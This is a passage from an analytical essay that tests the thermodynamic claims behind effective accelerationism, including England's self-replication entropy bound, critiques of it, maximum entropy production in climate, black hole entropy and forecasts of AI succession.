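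However, none of the seven steps guarantees that people survive. In the same interview, Verdon said that we will converge on whatever configuration of matter or information grows the most. If AI alone grew faster than humans working with AI, the sixth step would favour AI alone, and the seventh would imply that we should speed up that outcome. Verdon can accept the argument and still expect humans to survive only because he separately forecasts which combination will grow fastest.

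The movement's name and some of its ideas come from the British philosopher Nick Land, who developed accelerationism in the 1990s. A footnote to the *Notes* acknowledges that he, too, treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land's vision is much darker than the movement's. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile commentary on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to ending the human species and replacing it with an artificial superintelligence. He reached this conclusion through philosophy rather than England's physics. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that his ideas also contributed to the thinking behind DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal bureaucracy, even among people who would not accept everything he says.

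### Other conclusions from similar physics

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts from similar premises but argues for limiting the total heat that civilisation produces. It calls the growth of complex systems a physical imperative, describes intelligence as its latest form, and says that trying to stop that growth would go against the nature of life. But it also argues that heat from computing could push the Earth past a point of ecological collapse, which is why it proposes the limit.

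They cite Prigogine's dissipative structures and the constructal law, but not England. The constructal law is a proposal that flowing systems evolve to let their currents pass more easily. From these two ideas they infer that open systems naturally evolve to dissipate as much energy as possible. Prigogine's work doesn't support this, since his best-known principle is that dissipation falls to a minimum near equilibrium.

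Zhu and Zhu write civilisation's total rate of heat production as

E_total = E_base − E_opt + E_AI

Here E_base is the present rate, E_opt is the heat saved when AI replaces inefficient human management, and E_AI is the heat from running the AI. The paper predicts that E_opt will exceed E_AI at first. One of its examples is planning better routes for more than 40,000 large ships, which is estimated to use tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours for computing and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. A ton of ship's fuel contains about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so if these figures are right, the energy saved would be about ten thousand times the energy used for computing.

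Later, they fear, AI will use the savings to expand production and its own computing until E_AI overtakes E_opt. For illustration, they suggest that this might start once AI manages three times as much production as humans do today, and that total heat might pass the Earth's limit at ten times. They compare four paths:

- Without AI, heat grows along with the economy until it passes the Earth's limit.
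- On the accelerationist path, civilisation puts all the savings into more AI and runs as close to the limit as it can.
- On the environmentalist path, it keeps much of the savings and holds heat production below the present level.
- On the centrist path, which they prefer, it spends the savings on growth but brings total heat production back to about the present level.

They reject the accelerationist path because a civilisation at the limit would have no margin for surprises, such as a large solar flare. They worry that the environmentalist path would leave humanity too weak to deal with pandemics or asteroid impacts.

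Their concern about heat is reasonable in the long run, but its urgency depends on how fast energy use grows. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap roughly 3 watts per square metre. If all energy came from sources that add new heat, such as nuclear power, waste heat would reach that level after about 150 years of growth at 3% a year, or about 45 years at 10%.

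The centrist path also weakens the claim of a physical imperative. If civilisation can become more intelligent without producing more heat, then the growth of intelligence doesn't require ever more dissipation. And if people can choose among the four paths, then physics doesn't determine which one they take.

A more pessimistic version uses the same kind of premises to warn about AI. It assumes that the universe moves towards maximum entropy by the fastest available route, and that life speeds this up by spreading pockets of order that export entropy to their surroundings. Software can copy itself faster and with fewer resources than any organism, so this process would come to favour AI over people. Someone who accepts this but wants humanity to survive might try to tie the spread of AI to human wellbeing, or stop AI from surpassing people at creating order. The weak point is the assumption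 about the fastest route, because the second law doesn't specify how quickly entropy increases.

### Succession without thermodynamics

People predicted that machines would succeed humans long before e/acc, and the best-known arguments do not rely on England's physics. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of them in *Mind Children* (1988), arguing that human culture already changes far faster than human genes and that intelligent machines would be able to carry it on without us. He thought the development of such machines would be hard to stop, because societies that automated their work would become richer and outcompete those that did not. He regarded the machines as humanity's children, who would eventually go their own way, and thought people might join them by transferring their minds into machines.

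Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems through rewards), gave a talk on AI succession in 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable. His argument had four steps: no government or organisation can speak for all of humanity and decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and, over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

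People could still prevent succession under either argument. If countries made and enforced an agreement not to build superhuman AI, Sutton's first step would no longer hold, and the competition Moravec describes would be much weaker. Sutton's fourth step is also open to doubt, since the most intelligent people do not usually run countries or own the most land.

The thermodynamics in e/acc is meant to show that an agreement to hold back AI could not last. If physics favoured the capture of free energy as strongly as Jezos and bayeslord believe, such an agreement would be an improbable arrangement and would eventually fail. Thermodynamics is also supposed to explain why the same trend runs through cells, brains and markets, and to give people a cosmic reason to support it. Without that physics, the forecast is close to Moravec's, and would depend on evidence about whether AI can outcompete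 people and on whether governments can agree to prevent it.

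## Does heat production limit how replicators grow and die?

The e/acc argument assumes that replication is linked to the use of free energy. The formula that comes closest to giving this link a physical basis predates dissipative adaptation and comes from *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013). It sets a minimum for the entropy that a replicator must produce each time it makes a copy. This minimum seems to rise with how fast the replicator grows and how long its copies last.

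### From one bacterium to two

England started from local detailed balance, under which a change between two microscopic arrangements is e^(Q/k_BT) times as likely as its reverse, where Q is the heat released. Nobody can follow a bacterium atom by atom, so he grouped the arrangements into large-scale states. State I includes every arrangement in which a biologist would count one healthy bacterium about to start dividing, and state II includes those with two bacteria. The system includes the broth the bacteria feed on, so nothing drives it from outside, and their growth is an early stage in the broth's long relaxation to equilibrium.

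Many microscopic paths lead from I to II, and each produces some amount of entropy, s, in the system and bath together. Adding up all these paths and their reverses gives

P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨e^(−s)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over the paths from I to II. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

average s ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)]

England later used this theorem to argue for dissipative adaptation. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every path produces the same entropy. Suppose half the paths produce 2 units and the other half produce 10. The average is 6, but the lower bound given by the ratio of probabilities is only 2.7, because the paths that produce less entropy are much more likely to be reversed.

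To apply the theorem to a replicator, England considered a short time t. The chance that the replicator makes a copy is gt, where g is its copying rate. The chance that the new copy then turns back into exactly the materials it came from is δt, where δ is the rate of reversion. The time cancels, which leaves

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

If a replicator copies itself once an hour and a copy takes 100 hours on average to revert, each replication must produce at least 4.6 units of entropy.

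### Why growth and durability seemed to cost heat

For a given reversion rate, the highest copying rate the formula allows is δ multiplied by e raised to the entropy produced per copy. In the example, one more unit of entropy per copy would raise this maximum from 1 copy an hour to 2.7. If the copies became ten times as durable, the replicator would have to produce 2.3 more units of entropy per copy to keep copying at the same rate.

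England concluded that a replicator could grow faster by giving off more heat, if its durability and internal entropy stayed the same. He also suggested that replicators could compete by being simpler and quicker to fall apart. He thought the link between reproductive success and efficient metabolism now had "a clear and simple basis in physics".

But an upper limit on growth does not cause growth. As England noted, the formula also restricts only the ratio of the copying and reversion rates, so a replicator that did both a thousand times faster would have the same minimum. Replicators A and B from the discussion of dynamic kinetic stability show that a replicator with a higher minimum can release less heat. If their decay were reversion, the minimum would be 0.7 units for A and 1.4 for B, yet A released 100 k_BT per copy and B only 20.

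### England's estimates for RNA and a bacterium

England applied the formula to the self-copying RNA made by Lincoln and Joyce. Each copy forms when two pieces of RNA join through a single new bond and release pyrophosphate, a molecule of two linked phosphates. In a true reversal, pyrophosphate would attack the bond and restore the original pieces. England had no rate for this, so he used the rate of hydrolysis, in which water breaks the bond, and assumed that the true reversal was slower.

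The RNA bond has a hydrolysis half-life of about four years, and the RNA doubled in about an hour. From these figures England calculated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The actual reaction releases roughly 10, so the molecule seemed to work close to the limit. The corresponding DNA bond lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. Since the reaction supplies only about 10, England inferred that DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* presented the result as support for the hypothesis that RNA evolved before DNA.

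Reversing the division of an *E. coli* bacterium would mean turning a cell back into broth and carbon dioxide back into oxygen. England argued that this must be less likely than water breaking all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds, which hold its proteins together, within one 20-minute division. Each bond normally lasts about 600 years. Because the surviving cell would keep growing and dividing, he also included the chance of one of its daughters disintegrating. The combined probability is about e^(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), so the minimum entropy production is 6.7 × 10¹⁰ units, or 42 per peptide bond.

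The bacterium releases about 220 k_BT of heat per peptide bond, less than six times the minimum. An earlier draft, England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), put this ratio at less than three. England used the same data in both versions but changed his model of when the disintegration starts. Because the estimate depends so much on the model, it is weak evidence that *E. coli* operates near a physical limit.

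The minimum heat per division also depends very little on how fast the bacterium divides. In the published model, halving the division time from 20 minutes to 10 would raise the minimum by only about 4%. England acknowledged that his formula might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat. He expected the speed of the bacterium's slowest reactions to limit its growth more tightly.

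### The physics behind the inequality

England had treated the motion of the molecules as partly random. In *Biology and Nonequilibrium*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015) derived the same inequality from deterministic mechanics. He described each large-scale state as a collection of long-lived conditions, such as an unlit mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, and assumed that the system settles into these conditions much faster than it moves from one large-scale state to the other. He also found a quantum version of the inequality.

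In Ruelle's version, entropy production equals the logarithm of the ratio if one uses the true probability of reversal. The equation becomes an inequality if one substitutes the probability of a more likely, observable process, such as the breakdown of RNA in water. Even a crude substitute can be useful because only its logarithm enters the formula. Ruelle admired the argument but added that England's biological discussion deserved further scrutiny.

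His work therefore supports the inequality between large-scale states, but it doesn't establish that the growth and death rates biologists measure are the right ones to use in it. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) still introduces the inequality as a generalised second law with great significance for how life began.

### Death is not birth in reverse

Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, questioned the use of death rates as if death were the reverse of birth. In their model, a molecule X turns a raw material A into another X and later breaks down into a waste product B. If X copies itself twice an hour and breaks down once an hour, treating death as the reverse of birth gives ln 2, or about 0.7 units of entropy. This result would be the same whether making X released 5 k_BT or 500 k_BT.

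The entropy produced when A becomes X and then B depends instead on the difference in free energy between A and B, a difference that Saakian and Qian compare to the calorie count on a food label. With the other rate constants fixed, faster breakdown raises this entropy but lowers the ratio of births to deaths, so the ratio doesn't measure the entropy. They add that an organism gives off heat by staying alive, even when it is not reproducing.

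They describe the true reverse of a birth as an infant going back into the womb. They consider the probability of this impossible to estimate at present, and they reject death as a substitute even for calculating a minimum. This goes slightly too far. When death is more likely than reversal, as it surely is for infants, the death rate still gives a valid minimum, though that minimum may be too small to matter.

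### Why both rates cannot be fixed

England's model gives each replicator a fixed chance per hour of copying itself and a fixed chance per hour of reverting to its starting materials. Using the same theoretical framework as England, the physicist Artemy Kolchinsky argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) that no replicator can have both of these fixed chances without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

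His example uses two reversible reactions:

X + A ⇌ 2X

X ⇌ A

In the top reaction, X turns A into another X, and the reverse is "uncopying", in which one X causes another to revert. In the bottom reaction, X decays back into A by itself, and the reverse is the spontaneous formation of X. Copying and spontaneous formation both turn one A into one X, so they release the same free energy under the same conditions. Local detailed balance therefore requires

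copying / uncopying = spontaneous formation / spontaneous decay

where each term is the number of events per second.

Suppose copying makes 1,000 molecules of X a second and uncopying removes 1. Reversion can have a fixed rate per molecule only if most of it comes from spontaneous decay, so suppose decay removes 10 a second. Spontaneous formation must then make 10,000 a second, ten times as many as copying. Most molecules of X would form without help from existing ones, so X would hardly count as a replicator.

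If spontaneous formation makes only one molecule a second, copying dominates, as it should. But spontaneous decay then removes only one molecule every 1,000 seconds, and nearly all reversion happens by uncopying. Uncopying needs two molecules of X to meet, so doubling the concentration of X makes it four times as frequent. Each molecule's chance of reverting therefore depends on how many others there are, so the rate δ is no longer fixed.

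Kolchinsky also gives arguments that do not depend on this particular chemistry. In a dilute solution, each additional replicator adds slightly less entropy than the one before, because the solution is becoming more crowded. When he included this effect, fixed rates of copying and reversion led to

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

where n is the number of replicators and σ is the entropy produced in making one, before any correction for crowding. If σ is 20 and copying is 100 times as fast as reversion, the inequality fails once there are more than about 4.9 million replicators. No real replicator produces an unlimited amount of entropy per copy, so the two rates can't stay fixed as a population grows.

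The problem also arises in small populations. When the only replicator reverts, the opposite change is spontaneous formation, because there is no other replicator to copy. Together, the limits for these two changes and the limit for copying imply that copying can be no faster than spontaneous formation. This contradicts the definition of a replicator as something whose presence greatly speeds up the making of more.

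### Decay into waste

Many real replicators copy themselves and decay at roughly fixed rates per individual, which is possible because they decay into waste rather than into their starting materials. Copying and decay are therefore separate processes, each with its own free energy and barriers, and no universal law connects their rates. England tried to connect them by assuming that reversion to starting materials is slower than decay into waste. Under that assumption, ln(g/δ) remains a valid minimum when the decay rate replaces δ.

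The assumption can fail for RNA. When pyrophosphate is plentiful, reversion can take as little as a minute per nucleotide (RNA's building block), according to measurements that Kolchinsky cites. Hydrolysis takes four years, about two million times as long. Pyrophosphate also reduces the free energy that copying releases, but it doesn't change the minimum calculated from hydrolysis. Suppose an RNA copies itself once an hour and a copy reverts after ten hours on average. The minimum entropy production per copy is 2.3 units when calculated from reversion, but about 10 when calculated from hydrolysis. A molecule that produced 5 units per copy would be thermodynamically possible but fall below England's estimated limit.

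The argument that RNA beat DNA has the same weakness. A catalyst that speeds up the copying of DNA must also speed up the reverse reaction, but it need not speed up hydrolysis, in which water breaks the DNA. DNA's high stability in water therefore doesn't prevent it from copying itself quickly. England suggested that hydrolysis should be much easier when DNA is attached to the bacterial enzyme that copies it at about 1,000 base pairs a second, but local detailed balance doesn't require that.

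For *E. coli*, the assumption probably holds, but the resulting minimum for dissipation is useless. The bacteria die at a rate of about 0.0005 per generation, long before water could break all their peptide bonds. At that rate, England's formula gives a minimum of 7.6 k_BT per division, less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP. The estimated dissipation is 3.3 × 10¹¹ k_BT, more than 40 billion times as much. A mutant that died half as often would have a minimum only 0.7 k_BT higher.

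Kolchinsky shows that the formula cannot be rescued by redefining the large-scale states so that death counts as a way back from two bacteria to one. This makes the return far more likely but hardly changes the entropy produced by division, so the inequality becomes correspondingly weaker. The paths with 2 and 10 units of entropy show the same effect, since the easiest way back controls the ratio.

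He is less convincing when he questions whether total hydrolysis of a bacterium is more likely than its reversion. He imagines the parent cell running some of its chemistry backwards and warns against trusting common sense about such improbable events. That is a reason for caution about England's estimate of 6.7 × 10¹⁰, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is right, it is a real minimum for building a bacterium out of broth. However, it measures the durability of peptide bonds in water, which has little to do with how long bacteria live.

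The inequality between large-scale states holds despite all of these objections. Copying that rarely runs backwards has to produce entropy, so a growing population needs a supply of free energy. But the inequality doesn't support a general rule that replicators which dissipate more grow faster or last longer.

### How dissipation sharpens selection

A newer result connects dissipation to selection without using death rates. Kolchinsky (2025), in *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators*, compares a replicator's actual copying rate, ρ, with its fitness, f. He defines fitness as the highest copying rate it can reach, which happens when it is still rare. The free energy dissipated per copy, σ, in units of k_BT, must satisfy

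σ ≥ −ln(1 − ρ/f)

A replicator must dissipate at least 0.7 k_BT per copy to run at half its maximum rate, 2.3 k_BT at 90%, and 4.6 k_BT at 99%. The minimum rises because, to get closer to the maximum rate, a replicator must lose a smaller share of its copying to uncopying, which takes more free energy per copy.

The formula does not determine a replicator's top speed. At 90% of top speed, a replicator that can copy itself 1,000 times an hour has the same minimum as one that can copy itself once an hour. A better catalyst can raise fitness without changing how much free energy the reaction releases at given concentrations.

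Dissipation does affect how small a difference in fitness selection can act on. Suppose replicators live in a tank with a constant flow of liquid, and the fittest can copy itself at most once an hour. If the flow removes 0.9 of the population an hour, the fittest must copy itself 0.9 times an hour to keep its numbers steady, so it dissipates at least 2.3 k_BT per copy. A rival that can copy itself at most 0.85 times an hour will be washed out, but one with a maximum of 0.95 will survive even though it is less fit than the fittest. In general, selection can eliminate a rival only if its fitness is lower by a fraction of at least e^(−σ), where σ is the fitter replicator's dissipation per copy in units of k_BT.

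Kolchinsky applied this limit to published data on three real replicators. The percentages below follow from his values of σ.

| Replicator | Free energy dissipated per copy (k_BT) | Smallest fitness difference selection could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Prion, a misfolded protein that makes others misfold | 3.5 | 3% |
| Self-copying RNA | 5 | 0.7% |
| Self-copying peptide | 5.9 | 0.3% |

The prion figure is the least certain because researchers disagree about whether each prion copies itself at a fixed rate, as the formula assumes. The limit also applies only when the flow is steady and the replicators rarely form spontaneously.

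Such limits may have mattered for the first replicators, which perhaps had little free energy available, but the limits soon become unimportant as dissipation rises. In an effective population of 100 million, chance outweighs fitness differences smaller than about 1 in 100 million. The thermodynamic limit falls below that level once each copy dissipates about 18 k_BT, roughly the free energy from one molecule of ATP. Further dissipation does little to make selection more precise.

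## Does the principle hold for a planet or the universe?

The founders of e/acc extend England's hypothesis from driven molecules to civilisations and the universe. Size alone doesn't rule this out, because England's formula compares large-scale conditions, which can describe a forest or a city as well as a clump of nanoparticles. But the larger system must still meet the formula's requirements, and life or technology would have to increase the work that system absorbs.

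### What the formula requires

The formula applies to a system that exchanges heat with a heat bath and in which each condition we can observe covers a vast number of microscopic arrangements. The work factor can favour one outcome over another only if an outside drive does work on the system.

| Requirement | Tree and its soil | Earth | Observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many microscopic arrangements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
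| Heat bath | Surrounding air and ground | Space, but only roughly | Possibly the cosmic horizon |
| Outside drive | Sunlight | Sunlight | None known |

The tree fits the principle best. Suppose a boundary around the tree and its soil lets light and heat through but stops matter. The air and ground outside stay near 20 °C and absorb the tree's heat, while sunlight supplies usable energy. Sunlight acts more like a second, much hotter heat bath than like a push, but local detailed balance can still hold with two separate baths.

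The Earth's heat bath is harder to identify than that of a power station, which gives off heat to air at a known temperature. Singh and O'Neill (2021) point out in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* that no external thermostat sets the temperature towards which the climate would settle. The Earth radiates at about 255 kelvin into space at about 2.7 kelvin. Measured in units of k_BT, the heat it releases is more than ninety times greater if T is the temperature of space rather than the Earth's radiating temperature. That number is an exponent in England's formula, so the choice of T matters a great deal.

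Nothing outside the universe is known to do work on it, and it has been using up the free energy it started with. Without external work, the work factor, on which e/acc depends, drops out of the formula. The ordinary second law still applies, but it doesn't favour civilisations over anything else that produces entropy.

The unknown return probabilities are still an obstacle for the Earth, as they are for a civilisation. The planet absorbs about 10⁴⁵ k_BT of energy from sunlight in a year, with T set at 255 kelvin, so even a difference of one part in a trillion between two futures would leave an exponent of about 10³³.

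### A tree and the ground beneath it

A growing tree dissipates slightly less energy than bare ground that absorbs the same amount of light, even though it looks like a good example of dissipative adaptation because it catches light and uses it to grow. Its leaves store at most a few per cent of the light as sugar. The tree and whatever eats it eventually burn nearly all of that sugar, which releases the heat. If the tree dies and rots away, the same light turns into heat in the soil.

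Colour makes more difference. A broadleaf forest reflects roughly 15% of the sunlight that reaches it, dry sand perhaps 35%, and dark wet soil 10% or less. A forest therefore absorbs more sunlight than dry sand but less than dark wet soil.

Temperature is a better argument that a tree creates more entropy than bare ground, but the totals are equal if the heat leaves for space at the same temperature in both cases. Trees cool themselves by evaporating water, and heat creates more entropy when it is released at a lower temperature. Turning sunlight into heat at 25 °C creates about 9% more entropy than doing so at 50 °C, which bare ground can reach on a hot day. However, the heat from the hot ground then creates additional entropy as it passes into cooler air.

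### The Earth's energy budget

Singh and O'Neill model the whole planet as a surface under a single layer of air. The model Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight and radiates the rest back to space at 255 kelvin, at a rate of about 240 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total.

Photosynthesis captures roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. People use 20 trillion watts, equal to one part in 6,000 of that sunlight. The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of about 55 billion watts, or around one part in 2 million. Some of this energy would have become heat without us. For example, a solar panel diverts sunlight that would have warmed the ground, although a dark panel on pale ground also absorbs more sunlight than the ground would. Nuclear power is a clearer example of people adding to dissipation,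 because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei for a very long time.

A small change in the Earth's reflectivity can alter the planet's dissipation by more than all human energy use does. If the Earth reflected 29% of sunlight instead of 30%, it would absorb another 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, nearly 90 times as much as people use. Melting ice, spreading forests and changing clouds all affect reflectivity, so life can raise or lower the planet's dissipation without any organism becoming better at using energy.

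The same is true of entropy production. In Singh and O'Neill's model, the Earth produces 1,279 milliwatts per kelvin of entropy for each square metre of its surface, within a few per cent of an estimate from satellite observations. Their equations give about 1,550 for a perfectly black Earth and about 950 for one that reflects 60% of sunlight, as a mostly snow-covered planet might. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy production would therefore achieve far more by darkening the Earth than by building data centres.

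Absorbing sunlight does not require life. The Moon is lifeless and as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but per square metre its dark rock absorbs about a quarter more sunlight. It probably produces slightly less entropy than the Earth over the same area, because much of its heat leaves from ground that is very hot at midday. On Earth, air and oceans spread the heat around, which they would also do without life.

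Comparing human energy use with all the heat from sunlight may be unfair, since most of that heat does no work. Singh and O'Neill cite an estimate that the most power people could in theory take from the wind is at least 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, about twenty times human energy use. By this measure people already matter on a planetary scale, but it measures useful power, which can be high without high dissipation.

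Growth could also change the comparison, because after about 21 doublings data centres would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. If that energy came from new sources, such as nuclear fusion, the Earth would have to radiate at about 303 kelvin instead of 255, and its surface would be far too hot for most present life. It is physically possible for machines to dominate a planet's energy budget, but the budget itself is no reason to expect that they will.

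### A law of maximum entropy production

The best attempt at a thermodynamic law for planets is older than England's work. In 1975 the Australian climate scientist Garth Paltridge proposed that the climate settles into the state that produces entropy fastest. He applied this idea to the heat that winds and ocean currents carry from the tropics to the poles.

Suppose a warm region absorbs 300 watts per square metre and a cold region of equal area absorbs 180. If no heat passes between them, they radiate at 270 and 237 kelvin, and transport produces no entropy because there is no flow. If 60 watts per square metre pass from the warm region to the cold one, transport again produces no entropy, because the temperatures become equal. Entropy production peaks at a flow of about 30 watts per square metre, when the temperatures differ by 16 degrees, and the principle predicts this flow without any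 knowledge of the winds.

This worked well at first, according to Singh and O'Neill. Paltridge's model divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole and gave realistic values for the heat moving between them. His 1978 version, with 380 flows between boxes, matched global patterns of temperature and cloud surprisingly well. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Global Climate System* (Ozawa, Ohmura and colleagues, 2003) linked his result to earlier suggestions that turbulent fluids carry as much heat or momentum as they can. Other researchers reported that the climates of Mars and Saturn's largest moon, Titan, also supported the principle.

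However, some of the success may have come from what Paltridge put into the model. Another researcher, Mobbs, thought the good fit in the 1978 version was probably due to its pattern of reflectivity. The principle has also failed in cases where a general law should work:

- When researchers apply it to heat moving up through the atmosphere, it often predicts impossible conditions, such as layers of air that destroy entropy. Vertical flows account for most of the entropy produced on Earth.
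- Paltridge's method predicted almost no extra warming at the poles when carbon dioxide doubled, because it left out the effect of melting ice on reflectivity.
- Apart from conserving energy and mass, it takes no account of a planet's size or speed of rotation, both of which shape its winds.

Researchers can add the missing constraints, but with enough of them the ordinary equations determine the climate and the principle is no longer needed.

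Paltridge's principle concerns the entropy produced by heat flows within the climate, not the Earth's total entropy production. Maximising the total would favour a black planet, because absorbing sunlight and giving off radiation account for more than 95% of it. Winds, rain and other processes in matter produce the rest, about 35 to 58 milliwatts per kelvin per square metre in the estimates that Singh and O'Neill collect.

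The attempt to derive the principle from deeper physics came later. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, used a method from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which looks for the broadest spread of probability over all microscopic paths that fits what we know about a system. Leaving aside terms that depend on the start and end of a path, he found that

P(path) ∝ e^(Σ/2)

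where Σ is the entropy the path produces, in units of k_B. He concluded that the system should settle into the steady state with the highest entropy production that the constraints allow.

Dewar's expression closely resembles the one Maes uses but lacks the frenesy. It therefore can't predict which state the two-channel molecule favours unless someone adds the channels' speeds as a constraint.

Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, found other problems with two of Dewar's derivations. One leads to Prigogine's minimum principle instead when flows are proportional to the forces behind them, as they are near equilibrium. The other works only in that range, and neither produces the principle Paltridge used. Grinstein and Linsker argued that a later derivation by Dewar required the system to be very close to equilibrium. According to Singh and O'Neill,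 Dewar accepted this in 2009.

Defenders now often treat the principle instead as a way to make the best predictions from the information available, as *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle* does. Dewar had already written that the method's failures reveal missing constraints. That is a sensible way to use a forecasting tool, but if every failure counts as missing information, the successes can't show that nature favours dissipation.

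Axel Kleidon, a scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry, prefers to ask how much work the Sun's heating can yield. In the two-region example, an ideal engine running on the 30-watt flow would deliver about 1.8 watts, and less if the flow were larger or smaller. In *Working at the limit*, Kleidon (2023) admits that principles about maximum or minimum entropy production remain "quite obscure" and that scientists have mostly disregarded them.

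A limit on work is easier to defend than a law of maximum dissipation, but it doesn't follow that nature reaches the limit. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011) notes that Kleidon's argument depends on the assumption that the Earth's systems are free enough to adapt until they reach maximum power and then stay there. *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020) says that the limit predicts both the observed climate and its response to change very well, and extends the same view to living things and human societies.

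The climate claim is stronger than the claim about societies because measurements can test it. The argument for societies rests on their need for energy and resources, which is real but doesn't show that they maximise power. Even the climate work has met strong objections. The journal published Kleidon's paper although Nycander's *Review of the revised version of “Working at the limit”* recommended rejecting it, partly because its descriptions of entropy followed from basic thermodynamics and led to no quantitative predictions.

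### Black holes and the cosmic horizon

On the largest scale, gravity changes the comparison completely. A black hole's entropy, in units of k_B, is

S = 4πGM² / (ħc)

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷. Because the mass is squared, combining two equal black holes doubles their total entropy if they lose no mass.

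Cosmologists also assign entropy to the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) adds up the entropy of this horizon and everything inside it.

| Component | Entropy (k_B) |
|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon | 2.6 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 1.2 × 10¹⁰³ |
| Black holes left by stars | 2.2 × 10⁹⁶ |
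| Light left over from the Big Bang | 2.0 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang | 1.9 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gas in and between galaxies | 2.7 × 10⁸⁰ |
| Stars | 3.5 × 10⁷⁸ |

Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, raise the figure for the horizon to 2.99 × 10¹²². They warn that no single definition of entropy covers everything in the universe. They also warn that the horizon's entropy depends on whether dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant for ever. If dark energy fades, there may be no such horizon, but black holes would still have far more entropy than all the light, gas and stars.

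The Earth has produced roughly 6 × 10⁵⁴ units of entropy since it formed, if its present rate is typical. Dropping one kilogram of anything into a black hole of three solar masses adds about 3 × 10⁴⁷. Dropping in about 20,000 tonnes, the weight of a medium-sized cargo ship, would therefore produce as much entropy as the Earth has in 4.5 billion years, including the entropy from living things.

A civilisation that spanned the galaxy would produce more entropy, but still not enough. If it used all the light of the Milky Way's stars, about 10³⁷ watts, and released it as heat at 2.7 kelvin, it would produce 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ units of entropy a second. The real figure would be lower, because a machine has to be at least slightly warmer than space to get rid of its heat.

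If two black holes of three solar masses each merged without losing mass, their total entropy would rise by 1.9 × 10⁷⁸. The civilisation would need about 220 billion years to produce as much, or 16 times the age of the universe. (An estimate of over three trillion years in an online discussion of e/acc is more than ten times too high.) In a real merger, gravitational waves carry away some of the mass. If they took 5%, the merger would still produce as much entropy as the civilisation would in about 180 billion years.

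If the civilisation pushed one of the black holes aside to protect a nearby inhabited planet, it would prevent more entropy than it could produce in many times the age of the universe. Anyone who judged civilisations by their entropy production would have to count this rescue as a disaster.

### Subsystems, barriers and late growth

Supporters of e/acc can reply that England's formula doesn't have to cover the whole universe. The Sun drives the Earth, and the Earth contains many smaller driven systems. Even a box of air 100 metres above the ground would count as one. Most sunlight passes through it, so a tower that grew into the box would increase the dissipation there.

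The reply is correct, but the answer then depends on where we draw the box. The tower also shades the ground, so the ground dissipates less, and a box that includes both may show no gain. If the bias disappears when we enlarge the box, it is a poor guide to the future of a civilisation, let alone the universe.

The argument from black holes also has a weakness, because barriers block most routes to them. As a black hole, the Earth would have an entropy of about 10⁶⁶, but it would first have to be squeezed into a ball less than two centimetres across, and no known natural process can do that. A living planet could therefore be the most dissipative state within reach, even though it is far from the maximum. This is a good answer to the claim that everything should already have become a black hole. But it depends on barriers determining which states matter, and similar barriers might stop a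 civilisation from ever leaving its solar system.

Exponential growth in energy use cannot be relied on to close these gaps, because no civilisation can spread faster than light. The volume it could reach grows at most with the cube of time, so its energy use would eventually have to grow more slowly too. At 1% a year, human energy use would reach the output of the galaxy's stars in about 5,500 years, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so growth would have to slow long before then.

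The supply of matter also limits how much entropy a civilisation could create. Turning the entire mass of 100 billion Suns into heat at 2.7 kelvin would create about 5 × 10⁸⁰ units of entropy. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, with a mass of about 4 million Suns, already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ units.

A civilisation could produce much more entropy by waiting to use its energy, because each joule of heat creates more entropy as space gets colder. This is the best argument that life could eventually produce more entropy than black holes. But black holes will also turn into cold radiation, whether or not anyone is still alive, and that radiation will have more entropy than the black holes did. Egan and Lineweaver expect even supermassive black holes to evaporate within about 10¹¹⁰ seconds.

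## Would the same principle favour AI over people?

Even if physics favoured whatever dissipates the most energy at every scale, it wouldn't follow that physics favours AI. The e/acc argument relies on high energy dissipation, intelligence and self-maintenance always occurring together, but systems often have some of these properties without the others.

### Heat without intelligence

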